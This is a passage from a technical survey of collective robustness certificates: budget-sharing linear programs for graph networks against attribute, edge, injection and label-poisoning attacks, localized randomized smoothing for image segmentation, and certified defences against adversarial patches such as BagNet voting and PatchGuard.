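| Receptive fields | Certificates the attacker can defeat | Predictions certified together | Linear program before rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All disjoint | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Two share an input, two are separate | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
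| Two pairs, each sharing an input | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All four share an input | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The program assumes that the same three changes can make both outputs of a pair fail. But one output may fail only if a shared attribute is present, and the other only if it is absent. The program cannot account for such conflicts because it records only the number of changes at each input.

A simple bound shows how the size of the fields affects the gain. Suppose every input lies in $s$ fields and every certificate fails at $p$ changes. Then $r$ changes add at most $rs$ to the total count over all fields, and each defeated certificate uses up at least $p$ of that total. The attacker can therefore defeat at most

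$$\frac{r\,s}{p}$$

certificates. With ten 3×3 convolutions, each pixel lies in at most 441 fields. If it takes ten changed pixels to defeat each certificate, 100 changed pixels defeat at most 4,410 of the 65,536 in a 256×256 image, or 7%. The one-by-one count would certify no pixel at this budget.

If every input lies in every field, $s = N$ and the bound allows the attacker to defeat all $N$ certificates once $r$ reaches $p$, just as the one-by-one count does. Schuchardt and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate gains nothing without locality.

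### Results on graphs

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the certificate on three citation graphs (Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed) and two graphs built from text collections (Reuters-21578 and WebKB). They used five kinds of graph network, mostly with two layers. To make APPNP strictly local, they kept only the 64 largest PageRank weights for each node and set the rest to zero.

Most of the base certificates came from a smoothing method for binary data that Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann published in 2020. For attributes, the noise turned ones into zeros with probability 0.6 and zeros into ones with probability 0.002. The second probability is much lower because most attributes are zero. A Citeseer node has about 2,100 attributes, so turning zeros into ones with probability 0.6 would add over 1,200 false ones. The other base certificate, by Zügner and Günnemann, bounds a network's outputs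 by replacing each ReLU with linear limits, and uses no noise.

These are the average certifiable radii for graph convolutional networks:

| Graph | Attacker's changes | Base certificate | One by one | Collective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citeseer | Attribute deletions | Smoothing | 7.18 | 351.73 |
| Citeseer | Attribute additions | Linear limits | 17.12 | 971.36 |
| Reuters-21578 | Attribute deletions | Smoothing | 6.54 | 265.62 |
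| WebKB | Attribute deletions | Smoothing | 8.08 | 309.32 |

On Citeseer, the attacker could add at most 21 attributes to any one node, so 971 additions would have to involve at least 47 nodes.

The radii in the table do not give the number of changes that a typical prediction withstands. If $\omega(r)$ is the share of predictions certified at budget $r$, the average certifiable radius is

$$\bar{r} = \frac{\sum_r r\,\omega(r)}{\sum_r \omega(r)}.$$

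The average radius is an average of budgets weighted by the share of predictions certified at each one, so a few predictions certified at large budgets can raise it substantially. Suppose a certificate covers every prediction up to a budget of 10 changes, and 1% of them at budgets from 11 to 1,000. Its average radius is 242, although 99% of the predictions have no guarantee beyond ten changes.

Comparisons at a fixed budget or a fixed share are more informative, and they also show a large gain. With 21 attribute deletions on Cora-ML, the collective certificate covered 76.9% of a graph convolutional network's predictions. The one-by-one count could not have certified any of them, because Schuchardt and colleagues used a million samples and set the error rate of each estimate low enough for all the estimates to hold together with 99% confidence. Even if all million samples agree, this allows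 no more than about 20 deletions per node. In another test, where the attacker could also delete edges, the one-by-one count certified half of the predictions for at most 6 attribute deletions, and the collective certificate did so for up to 39.

When an attacker can make two kinds of change, a single number $p_n$ is not enough. A certificate might fail at eight attribute deletions, at five edge deletions, or at four attribute deletions combined with two edge deletions. The program stores all such minimal combinations and counts an output as lost if the changes in its receptive field reach any of them. It can also limit the changes at each node, even if the base certificate has no such limit. On Cora-ML, allowing only one edge deletion per node more than doubled the share of certified predictions at a total budget of 1,000 deletions.

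The certified share depends on the structure of the graph as well as the strength of the base certificates. Cora-ML had the highest certified shares when predictions were certified one by one, but PubMed had the highest with the collective certificate. All these results come from the linear program, which took 0.29 seconds per certificate on Citeseer and almost six minutes on PubMed. The integer program took up to 94 hours on small budgets of at most 12 changes. Where both programs could run, their certified shares differed by no more than 4.3%.

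### Tightness for smoothing

Schuchardt and colleagues prove that the integer program is tight when it uses the smoothing certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues. This means that no method could certify more predictions from only the receptive fields and the probability of each majority label under noise.

The proof constructs a model for which the guarantee is exact. It takes the attacker's best division of the budget and builds one altered graph from it. Outputs whose certificates hold keep their original classifier. Each of the others gets the worst classifier that the smoothing certificate allows. This classifier counts how many of the altered bits in its own field still have their original values, then returns the original label with a probability that depends on the count. One can choose these probabilities so that the label has the required probability $q$ on the original graph but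 loses its majority on the altered one. All these classifiers fail on the same graph, so exactly the certified number of predictions survives.

A trained network is unlikely to resemble this construction, so it may be much more robust than the certificate can show. Proving that would require more information about the network, such as its weights. The result also applies only to the integer program, but the experiments used the linear program.

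### Attackers who extend the receptive field

If the attacker can add edges freely, the receptive fields of a two-layer network have to cover the whole graph, so the collective certificate has no advantage. An attacker who can add only a few edges cannot extend every field at once, but the program doesn't account for this limit because it fixes the fields before dividing the budget.

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) includes the new edges in the division. The attacker adds nodes with arbitrary attributes to a graph, each with a limited number of edges. The defence smooths the classifier by randomly deleting edges and nodes, so an added node can influence a prediction only if an entire path from it to the node being classified survives.

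Let $\pi$ be the probability that one step of a path survives, and let $m_i$ be the number of paths of length $i$ from added nodes to a given node. In a two-layer network, the probability that at least one path survives is at most

$$1 - (1-\pi)^{m_1}\,(1-\pi^2)^{m_2}.$$

Lai and colleagues assume that a single surviving path always changes the prediction. The majority label is then safe if the probability that at least one path survives is less than half the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels. They use an optimisation program to look for the edges that push as many target nodes as possible past this limit.

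In one test on Citeseer, the noise deleted each edge with probability 0.9 and each node with probability 0.8, so $\pi$ was 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Even if a node gets the same label in every noisy copy, its certificate fails when 35 added nodes are connected directly to it, because $1 - 0.98^{35}$ is just over one half. The one-by-one count therefore fell from 100% of the target nodes at 20 added nodes to 0% at 50.

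With 140 added nodes, 6.6% of the graph's size, the collective certificate still covered 81.2% of the 100 target nodes. The bound above explains most of this result. Each added node could have four edges, so the attacker had 560 edges, enough to attach 35 to each of 16 targets. That would leave 84 of the 100 targets covered, and the attacker can gain a little more through longer paths. Computing the certificate took about a minute.

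At 20 added nodes, the linear program certified only 97%, less than the one-by-one count. Lai and colleagues attribute this partly to the fractional values and recommend using both counts. The noise is a larger drawback, because it lets a neighbour's message through only 2% of the time. Lai and colleagues excluded noise levels at which the classifier was less accurate than one that ignores the graph, but this much noise still limits how much neighbours can inform a prediction.

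### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also poison the training data, and must then use the same poisoned training set against all predictions, just as with a single altered input. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) derive a collective certificate for an attacker who flips training labels. They use the fact that infinitely wide networks, trained with a suitable loss, make the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classifier based on similarities between examples. They then write the conditions for the optimal support vector machine as constraints in an integer program that searches over all permitted label flips.

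They tested the certificate on the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with 20 labelled nodes for training. When the attacker could flip four labels, the one-by-one count certified no predictions for any of the networks, while the collective certificate certified more than 40% of predictions for each network shown. The program tracks which labels the attacker flips, so it can use the conflicts between attacks that the 2021 program ignores. This gain does not depend on receptive fields. Part of it may come from having only two classes, since an attack that pushes every prediction towards one class leaves the nodes already in that class unchanged.

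This precision takes a lot of computation. The collective tests on real graphs covered only 50 nodes at a time. The result is also exact only for infinitely wide networks. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the method's limit at 100 to 200 training labels in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. Their own method scales further. It divides the labels or edges into groups, trains a separate network on each group and takes a majority vote, so each poisoned label or added edge affects only one network. Small groups contain too little data to train on, so each network first adds predicted labels or edges to its group. The resulting guarantee covers each node separately.

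*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives a collective certificate for this kind of vote, with one poisoning budget for all test points. A poisoned network can change its votes on every test point, so the attacker does not have to divide the budget between test points, as it would with disjoint receptive fields. The collective count can still be higher than the one-by-one count if different predictions depend on different networks. Suppose five networks vote on three yes-or-no predictions, and each prediction wins by three votes to two. Networks 1, 2 and 3 support the first, networks 3, 4 and 5 the second, and networks 1, 2 and 4 the third. An attacker who controls one network can overturn any one of the predictions, so the one-by-one count is zero. But no network supports all three, so at least one prediction survives and the collective count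 is one.

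## Certifying softly local models with localized smoothing

The certificate for strictly local models gains nothing once every output can depend on the whole input, because every change then counts in full against every output. Schuchardt and colleagues introduced localized smoothing for such models in the same paper as the term "softly local". It smooths each output with its own noise pattern, weak in the part of the input that the output probably needs and strong elsewhere. The pattern determines how much a change at each input counts against that output, and an optimisation program then divides the attacker's single budget as before.

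### A noise pattern for each output

For image segmentation, the method divides the image into a grid of cells. To label the pixels in one cell, it adds weak Gaussian noise inside that cell and stronger noise further away. It runs the network on many noisy copies, keeps only the labels inside the cell and takes a majority vote for each pixel. It repeats this for every cell and combines the results to label the whole image.

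Schuchardt and colleagues increase the noise linearly with the distance between cells. In a grid with $W$ columns, the standard deviation in cell $(k,l)$ when the network is labelling cell $(i,j)$ is

$$\sigma = \sigma_{\min} + (\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_{\min})\,\frac{\max(|i-k|,\,|j-l|)}{W}.$$

One of their settings uses three rows, five columns, $\sigma_{\min} = 0.15$ and $\sigma_{\max} = 1.0$. For a corner cell, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 in the cell itself and 0.32 in the cells that touch it, rising to 0.49, 0.66 and, in the farthest column, 0.83. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.83 hides nearly everything in that column.

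All pixels in a cell share the same noisy copies, so an image of 166×250 pixels needs 15 sets of copies instead of 41,500. The drawback is that a pixel at the edge of its cell has neighbours on one side with twice as much noise as those on the other, although both sides may be equally relevant to its label.

### From noise levels to a base certificate

Noise is isotropic if it has the same strength everywhere and anisotropic if it does not. Let $\sigma^{(n)}_d$ be the standard deviation at input $d$ when the method smooths output $n$. Dividing every input by its own standard deviation turns anisotropic Gaussian noise into isotropic noise with a standard deviation of 1. The usual certificate then applies, with a radius of $\Phi^{-1}(q_n)$, where $q_n$ is the vote share of the majority label. In the original units, the label cannot change as long as

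$$\sum_d \frac{(x'_d - x_d)^2}{\big(\sigma^{(n)}_d\big)^2} < \big(\Phi^{-1}(q_n)\big)^2.$$

Each squared change has a weight of $1/\sigma^2$, so changes count less where the noise is stronger. In the example, the weight is 44 in the corner cell and 1.45 in the farthest column, about 31 times less.

*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) proves this certificate for classifiers with a single output. It shows that $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ changes by at most 1 when the input moves by one unit of the rescaled distance. The certified region is an ellipsoid that is longer in directions with stronger noise.

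For a single output, an ellipsoidal certificate does not help against an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget, who can make all the changes where the noise is weakest. The guaranteed radius is $\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$, the same as for isotropic noise at the lowest level. Eiras and colleagues compare ellipsoids by volume, using the geometric mean of the standard deviations to calculate an equivalent radius. If a quarter of the inputs have noise of 0.25, the rest have noise of 1.0, and the vote share $q$ is 99%, the equivalent radius is 1.64 but the guaranteed radius is only 0.58.

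Uniform noise gives a similar certificate for attackers with an $\ell_1$ budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. If the noise at input $d$ is uniform between $-\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_d$, the results of Eiras and colleagues imply that the label is safe as long as

$$\sum_d \frac{|x'_d - x_d|}{\lambda_d} < 2q - 1.$$

In one dimension, this is because a change of $s\lambda$ moves a fraction $s/2$ of the noisy copies out of the original interval. In the worst case, all of these copies had the majority label, so its share falls from $q$ to $q - s/2$, which is above one half only if $s < 2q - 1$.

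The threshold that Schuchardt and colleagues give in both their main text and appendix, $\Phi^{-1}(q)$, is too large. At $q = 0.99$ it would be 2.33, but the two sets of noisy copies no longer overlap after a change of $2\lambda$, so the original vote provides no information about the new one. The error does not affect their results, because none of their experiments uses uniform noise.

### Sharing the budget

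Let $b_d$ be the squared change at input $d$. As in the program for strictly local models, let $t_n$ be 1 if the attacker has defeated the certificate of output $n$ and 0 otherwise. The number of predictions that must survive an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ is at least

$$\min_{b \ge 0,\; t \in \{0,1\}^N} \; N - \sum_n t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_d \frac{b_d}{\big(\sigma^{(n)}_d\big)^2} \ge t_n \big(\Phi^{-1}(q_n)\big)^2, \quad \sum_d b_d \le \epsilon^2.$$

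The first constraint applies to every output. The weights replace the receptive-field indicator, so a change can now count partly against an output.

In this example, a model has four outputs, each with its own cell, and the attacker's budget is 0.7. The noise for each output has a standard deviation of 0.25 in its own cell and 1.0 in the other three, so a squared change has a weight of 16 in the output's own cell and 1 elsewhere. Every vote share is 99%, so a certificate fails when the weighted sum of squared changes reaches $2.326^2 \approx 5.41$.

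Considered one by one, all four certificates fail, because an attacker who uses the whole squared budget of 0.49 in one output's cell reaches 16 × 0.49 = 7.84, above the threshold of 5.41. But the attacker can only do this to one output at a time. If the attacker puts $b$ of this budget in an output's own cell and the rest elsewhere, the sum is $16b + (0.49 - b)$, which reaches 5.41 only when $b$ is at least 0.33. Defeating two certificates would take 0.66, more than the whole squared budget, so at least three predictions are guaranteed not to change.

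With larger budgets the attacker can defeat more of them. The best way to defeat $k$ certificates is to divide the budget equally among their cells, which requires

$$\epsilon^2 \ge \frac{5.41\,k}{16 + (k-1)}.$$

| Certificates defeated | Budget needed with noise of 1.0 elsewhere | Budget needed if outputs are strictly local |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
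| 4 | 1.07 | 1.16 |

The last column assumes infinite noise outside each output's cell, so changes there have zero weight. Noise of 1.0 there already provides most of the benefit of infinite noise. With isotropic noise of 0.25 and the same vote share, a budget of 0.58 would defeat all four certificates at once, because any perturbation counts equally against every output.

In all their experiments, Schuchardt and colleagues use the faster linear program, which allows fractional values. In the example it leaves 2.28 predictions, which rounds up to three.

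They also make the program smaller. Since all the inputs in a cell have the same noise, one budget variable per cell is enough. Outputs in the same cell whose thresholds are nearly equal can share a variable if the program rounds their thresholds down, which keeps the certificate valid but makes it slightly weaker. With 24 cells and 2,048 threshold values per cell, a street scene of 512×1024 pixels needs about 49,000 variables instead of more than 524,000. In the image experiments, solving the program took a few seconds per budget, while running the network on the noisy copies took one to twenty minutes per image.

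### Why the proof does not assume locality

The noise determines the weights, and the network affects the certificate only through its vote shares. The proof therefore holds for any network, even one whose output depends only on distant pixels.

Soft locality matters because it keeps the vote shares high. If a network hardly uses distant pixels, strong noise there rarely changes its label. If it relies on them, the noisy copies get different labels and the certificate weakens. In the example with four outputs, the program certifies three predictions at a budget of 0.7 only if the vote shares are above about 98%. Below about 94%, it certifies none. The method abstains when no label has more than half the votes.

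If the vote shares stayed at 99%, isotropic noise of 1.0 would be much better than localized noise, because it would certify all four outputs up to a budget of 2.33. But noise that strong would also hide the pixels each output needs most. Localized noise may give a better combination of accuracy and robustness than any level of isotropic noise, but that depends on the network and has to be tested.

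### SegCertify and center smoothing

The main point of comparison is SegCertify, which *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) introduced for isotropic noise. SegCertify is meant to guarantee that an attacker cannot change any label it returns. Smoothing the whole set of labels as a single label fails, because a few unstable pixels can give every noisy copy a different set of labels. Certifying each pixel and taking the smallest radius also fails, because one unstable pixel can reduce that radius to zero.

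SegCertify abstains on unstable pixels. It sets a threshold $\tau$ of at least one half and labels a pixel only if a statistical test shows that the label's vote share exceeds $\tau$. All labeled pixels have the same certified radius, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$, for example, the radius is 0.17. Most abstentions occur where objects of different classes meet.

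If each of 41,500 guarantees holds with 99% probability, as many as 415 may be expected to fail. To keep the chance of even one failure below 1%, the simplest correction for multiple tests is to test every pixel at a level of 1% divided by 41,500. SegCertify can use the less strict Holm correction, which applies that level only to the pixel with the strongest evidence, divides 1% by 41,499 for the next one, and so on until a test fails. Fischer and colleagues report certified accuracies of up to 88% of pixels on Cityscapes and 55% on Pascal Context, a more varied collection of photographs.

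They also write that the collective certificate for strictly local models could in principle apply to segmentation, but that modern segmentation networks commonly rely on global information. Later work builds on SegCertify. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) starts from its rule for abstaining, and *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) uses diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise.

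Schuchardt and colleagues use a modified version of SegCertify as their baseline. They count how many predictions are robust instead of testing whether all of them are, and give each pixel its own confidence bound instead of a common threshold. These changes make the baseline at least as strong as the original. Localized smoothing with a single grid cell is the same as this baseline, so with a suitable grid it can always match the baseline.

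Their other baseline is center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein published in 2021. It treats all the outputs as one object and bounds how far that object can move under attack. If the distance is the number of labels that differ, the bound is a collective certificate, but it doesn't identify which labels stay the same. For example, if 80 of 100 labels are correct and the certificate guarantees that at least 90 stay the same, the attacker could change ten correct labels, so only 70 are guaranteed to stay correct.

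### Results on photographs

Schuchardt and colleagues tested a U-Net on 100 photographs from Pascal-VOC, a standard segmentation dataset, at half their original size. They trained a separate network for each noise setting, with the same noise they used for certification.

They measured the quality of the labels by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap, divided by the area that either covers, and averaged over classes. They measured robustness by the average certifiable radius, which is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against budget. Certified accuracy is the share of pixels that are both correctly labelled and certified at a given budget. One setting dominates another if it has both a higher mIoU and a larger average radius.

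The first test used the strictly local version of the U-Net, which sees only one quarter of the image at a time. Noise outside that quarter has no effect on the labels, so it can be infinitely strong. Localized smoothing had the same mIoU as SegCertify and a larger average radius. The paper gives the largest gain as 22.4 percentage points, which presumably means 0.224, since the radius is a distance. Both methods dominated center smoothing. The result confirms that sharing the budget helps, but it isn't evidence of soft locality, because the masks had already removed all distant influence.

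For the ordinary U-Net, Schuchardt and colleagues used the grid of three rows and five columns. Localized smoothing dominated SegCertify among models with an mIoU above 35.3%, with both methods using 10,240 noisy copies per pixel. For example, isotropic noise of 0.1 gave an mIoU of 46.3% and an average radius of 0.24. Localized noise with $\sigma_{\min} = 0.09$ and $\sigma_{\max} = 0.2$ raised the mIoU by 6.1 points but the radius only to 0.25, so the benefit at this setting was mostly in accuracy rather than robustness.

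The gain depended on the linear program for sharing the budget. With $\sigma_{\min} = 0.15$ and $\sigma_{\max} = 1.0$, certifying predictions one by one gave no certificates beyond a budget of 0.45, and did worse than SegCertify with isotropic noise of 0.2. The linear program raised the largest certifiable budget to 1.15.

But localized smoothing had run the network on 15 times as many images as SegCertify, because each of the 15 cells needs its own noisy copies. When SegCertify also used 153,600 copies, it dominated at most settings. Localized smoothing kept an advantage only for models with an mIoU between 52.4% and 57.8% or above 60.8%. These models are fairly accurate, so the remaining gain may still be useful.

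More copies also allow larger radii. With the simplest correction for 41,500 pixels, 10,240 unanimous copies show that the share is at least 99.85%, which gives a radius of $2.97\,\sigma$. This explains the limit of 0.45 for noise of 0.15. With 153,600 unanimous copies, the radius is $3.72\,\sigma$, a quarter larger.

The certified budgets are also small in absolute terms. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each. This perturbation has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.73, which exceeds the largest certifiable budget of 1.15. A budget of 1.15 spread evenly over the whole image allows each colour value to change by less than 1/255.

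### DeepLabv3 on street scenes

Localized smoothing did much worse with DeepLabv3 on 50 street scenes from Cityscapes, where Schuchardt and colleagues used a grid of four rows and six columns. They first gave both methods 153,600 copies per pixel, which meant running the network on 24 times as many images for localized smoothing. Even then, localized smoothing gave stronger certificates only for models with an mIoU of 21% or less, which would be too inaccurate to be of much practical use. With equal numbers of images, the limit fell to 11%.

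They suggest three possible reasons:

- To save computation, they trained these networks with isotropic noise at the level $\sigma_{\min}$, so the networks had never seen the stronger noise used for distant cells.
- The distance between cells may be a poor guide to what DeepLabv3 uses.
- DeepLabv3 may simply be less local than the U-Net, because it uses dilated convolutions to widen its receptive field.

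The paper does not directly test any of these explanations. The difference in training is unlikely to be a sufficient explanation in general, because the graph networks that benefited from localized smoothing were also trained only at the lowest noise level. The distant attacks by Nakka and Salzmann make lower locality plausible, but a better test would be to measure the gradients of both networks, or to add noise only to distant cells and record how often the labels change.

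### A certificate for binary data

The smoothing method of Bojchevski and colleagues is too slow for the binary attributes of citation graphs, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of different noise levels and localized smoothing needs several. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore developed a faster certificate, which they call variance-constrained certification.

It averages the network's softmax scores over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. Let $\mu$ be the average score of the predicted label and $\zeta$ its variance. Let $\pi_x(z)$ be the probability that the noise turns the input $x$ into $z$, and define

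$$\rho = \sum_z \frac{\pi_{x'}(z)^2}{\pi_x(z)}.$$

This number is 1 if the attacker changes nothing, and it grows as the noisy copies of the altered input become less like those of the original. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average score after the attack is at least

$$\mu - \sqrt{\zeta\,(\rho - 1)}.$$

The label is safe if this is above one half, because no other label can then have a higher score. Rearranging gives the condition

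$$\rho < 1 + \frac{(\mu - \tfrac12)^2}{\zeta}.$$

(The theorem in the main text omits the square, but the proof includes it.) A high average score and a low variance both help. For Gaussian noise, a similar certificate can be stronger than the vote-based one when some noisy copies get the wrong label but the correctly labeled ones have high scores. The vote-based certificate is better when nearly all copies get the right label with only moderate scores.

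The noise changes each bit independently, so $\rho$ is a product with one factor for each bit the attacker changes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, as the program requires. If the noise deletes ones with probability $\theta^-$ and adds ones with probability $\theta^+$, the weights of a deletion and an addition by the attacker are

$$w_{\text{del}} = \ln\left(\frac{(1-\theta^+)^2}{\theta^-} + \frac{(\theta^+)^2}{1-\theta^-}\right), \qquad w_{\text{add}} = \ln\left(\frac{(\theta^-)^2}{1-\theta^+} + \frac{(1-\theta^-)^2}{\theta^+}\right).$$

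With the addition probability of 0.01 that Schuchardt and colleagues used, the weights are as follows:

| Probability that the noise deletes a one | Weight of an attacker's deletion | Weight of an attacker's addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.49 | 2.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 1.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

If the average score is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weighted sum must stay below $\ln 17 \approx 2.83$. Where the noise deletes 75% of the ones, the prediction withstands ten deletions or one addition. Where the noise deletes 95%, the prediction withstands 85 deletions or 18 additions.

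If both probabilities are one half, the noise replaces the attributes with coin flips and both weights are zero. Localized smoothing can reproduce the collective certificate for strictly local models by using such noise outside each receptive field. But the proof assumes that both methods use the variance-constrained certificate. The earlier experiments mostly used the method of Bojchevski and colleagues, so the proof does not show that localized smoothing would match all the results of those experiments.

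### Results on citation graphs

Graphs have no grid, so Schuchardt and colleagues divided each one into five clusters of closely connected nodes. When smoothing the predictions for one cluster, they ranked the others by how many edges connected them to it, and added more noise to those with fewer such edges. They fixed the addition probability at 0.01 and varied only the deletion probability, from a chosen minimum up to 0.95. Attackers could change attributes but not edges.

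Both methods used 500,000 noisy copies in total, which left localized smoothing with 100,000 per cluster. These are the results compared with isotropic smoothing:

| Network and graph | Attacker deletes attributes | Attacker adds attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APPNP, Citeseer | Average radius up to three times as large, with accuracy about 7 points higher | Better combinations of accuracy and radius, but a smaller gain |
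| Six-layer GCN, Citeseer | Radius at least 50% larger for some models; accuracy up to 4 points higher | Some isotropic models are more robust |
| APPNP, Cora-ML | Radius at least 50% larger with accuracy 8.6 points lower, or 20% larger with accuracy 2.8 points lower | No gain over the most robust isotropic models |

The gain in accuracy on Citeseer is surprising because noise usually makes a classifier less accurate. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest that deleting the attributes of distant nodes acts as regularisation, while the nearby attributes stay mostly intact. This would fit soft locality, but the effect does not occur on Cora-ML.

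Part of the gain in robustness comes from the variance-constrained certificate, since the isotropic baseline used the method of Bojchevski and colleagues. For APPNP on Citeseer, the new certificate beat that baseline even with isotropic noise. When both smoothing methods used the new certificate, localized smoothing still had much larger radii, and the 7-point difference in accuracy remained. Localized noise therefore also contributes to the gain, at least for deletions.

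Additions are the new certificate's main weakness. On the six-layer GCN, its average radius for additions before sharing the budget was at least 50% below the largest achieved by the method of Bojchevski and colleagues. The linear program narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it. Each addition by an attacker has a high weight unless the noise deletes nearly all attributes. Raising the noise's addition probability to 10% or 20% would lower the weights but would also give each Citeseer node hundreds of false attributes.

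The weak certificate explains much of the GCN's poor result for additions, so that result does little to support the conjecture that APPNP is more local than the GCN.

### Choosing the noise pattern

Localized smoothing requires guessing which inputs matter, and a poor guess can do more harm than good. A finer grid can more closely match how the network actually uses the image, but each additional cell needs its own noisy copies. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore suggest more efficient sampling, or deterministic base certificates that need no sampling. Any such certificate would work in their program if it has the form of a weighted sum below a threshold.

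The noise pattern must also be the same for the original and the altered input, because the proof compares two sets of noisy copies that differ only in where they are centred. The grids meet this condition because they depend only on pixel positions. The clusters also meet it because they depend only on edges that the attacker in these experiments could not change.

Choosing the noise pattern separately for each input can invalidate the certificate. Eiras and colleagues choose the noise levels for each test image to make the certified ellipsoid as large as possible, so an attacker who alters the image could also alter the noise. They use a memory-based procedure to keep their guarantees valid, and they acknowledge that this dependence on the data is a major drawback.

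This restriction matters for transformers, where the important tokens differ from text to text. If the noise depended on the attention map of the current text, an attacker could change the noise by changing the text, and the certificate would not be valid without further safeguards. A noise pattern based on averages over many texts would keep the certificate valid, but it could only reflect regularities shared across texts, such as a preference for recent tokens.

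## Narrowing or widening what a network sees

Localized smoothing fits its noise to a network's existing locality. A designer can instead change the network so that its features depend on a smaller or larger part of the image. Narrowing them is most useful against adversarial patches, which replace one small region of an image with arbitrary content, as a sticker on a road sign does. A patch of 32×32 pixels covers only 2% of a 224×224 colour photograph but can change it by up to 55 in the $\ell_2$ norm, while the largest budget that localized smoothing certified on photographs was 1.15. A defence can't limit the size of such a change, so it has to limit how many of the network's features the change can reach.

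### Voting by window

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a classifier from small windows to make its decisions easy to trace. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s in which 1×1 convolutions replace many of the 3×3 ones, so each feature in the last layer depends on a window only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier scores every window for every class. The class with the highest average score becomes the label, so the arrangement of the windows in the image has no effect.

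BagNets did surprisingly well on ImageNet. Those with 17-pixel windows ranked the correct class in their top five for 80.5% of images, and those with 33-pixel windows did so for 87.6%. Some of the clues they used were odd. For example, they often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for photographs.

Averaging the windows' scores gives no protection, since a patch can produce an enormous score in the few windows it touches. The simplest remedy is to give each window one vote. Suppose the windows are 17 pixels wide and start every 8 pixels. In a 224-pixel image, 26 of them fit along each axis, or 676 in total. Along one axis, a window overlaps a 32-pixel patch if it starts no more than 16 pixels before the patch's first pixel and no more than 31 pixels after it. Six of those 48 possible starting points are multiples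 of 8, so the patch touches at most 6 × 6 = 36 windows. At worst, all 36 switch from the leading class to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 72. A lead of more than 72 votes therefore guarantees that no patch of this size can change the label, whatever its content or position.

Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, give the general formula. For a patch of width $p$ and windows of width $r$ with a stride of $s$, the number of windows touched along each axis is at most

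$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil.$$

With a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 8, the required lead rises quickly as the windows get wider:

| Window width (pixels) | Windows in the image | Windows touched at most | Lead must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 729 | 25 | 50 |
| 17 | 676 | 36 | 72 |
| 33 | 576 | 64 | 128 |
| 65 | 400 | 144 | 288 |
| 97 | 256 | 256 | impossible |

A patch in the middle of the image overlaps every 97-pixel window, although each window is less than half as wide as the image. The proof already fails with 81-pixel windows, because the patch can overlap more than half of them.

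Xiang and colleagues give the theoretical receptive field of an ordinary ResNet-50 as 483 pixels (427 in versions that apply the stride one layer later), so a patch anywhere in the image lies in the receptive field of all 49 final features. A small effective receptive field doesn't help, because the proof needs strict locality and treats every feature the patch can influence as lost, however weak that influence is.

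An attack by Xiang and colleagues on this network shows a benefit and a limit of soft locality. They classified each final feature separately, on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. A patch covering 3% of the image raised the share of misclassified features from 15% to 56%. Many features were still classified correctly even though the patch was in their receptive field, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to the greater influence of pixels near a field's centre. The network still misclassified 99% of the images, because the patch produced abnormally large scores in the features it controlled, and these dominated the average.

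### Deleting suspicious windows

PatchGuard uses the windows' scores instead of giving each window an equal vote. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero and deletes the 6×6 block of windows with the highest total for that class. The class with the highest remaining total wins. If a patch adds a large score for a wrong class, the defence deletes either the block the patch affects or one with at least as high a total for that class. The wrong class's remaining total therefore can't exceed what it originally got from windows the patch can't affect.

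The right class can lose its score from two blocks, one that the patch erases and one that the defence deletes. Suppose the right class scores 100 in total, its closest rival scores 60, and no block contributes more than 15 of that 100. The right class keeps at least 70, which is still more than 60, so the label doesn't change.

On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, this method correctly labelled and certified 26.0% of the test images. Clipped BagNet, an earlier defence that limits each window's score, certified 7.1%. Part of the gain came from how Xiang and colleagues trained their BagNet, with the highest-scoring block of the right class hidden. Without this step, it certified 13.3%.

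The middle window width worked best on the ten-class subset. The defense certified 82.8% of images with 9-pixel windows, 86.7% with 17-pixel windows and 86.0% with 33-pixel windows. The widest windows gave the most accurate classifier, but the patch overlapped more windows at that width.

### Voting by strip

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, get strict locality from any classifier by hiding most of the image. The classifier labels the image once for every position of a small visible block or narrow strip, and the method returns the most common label. There are few enough positions to try them all, so the method doesn't need the random samples that randomized smoothing relies on, and its certificate holds with certainty.

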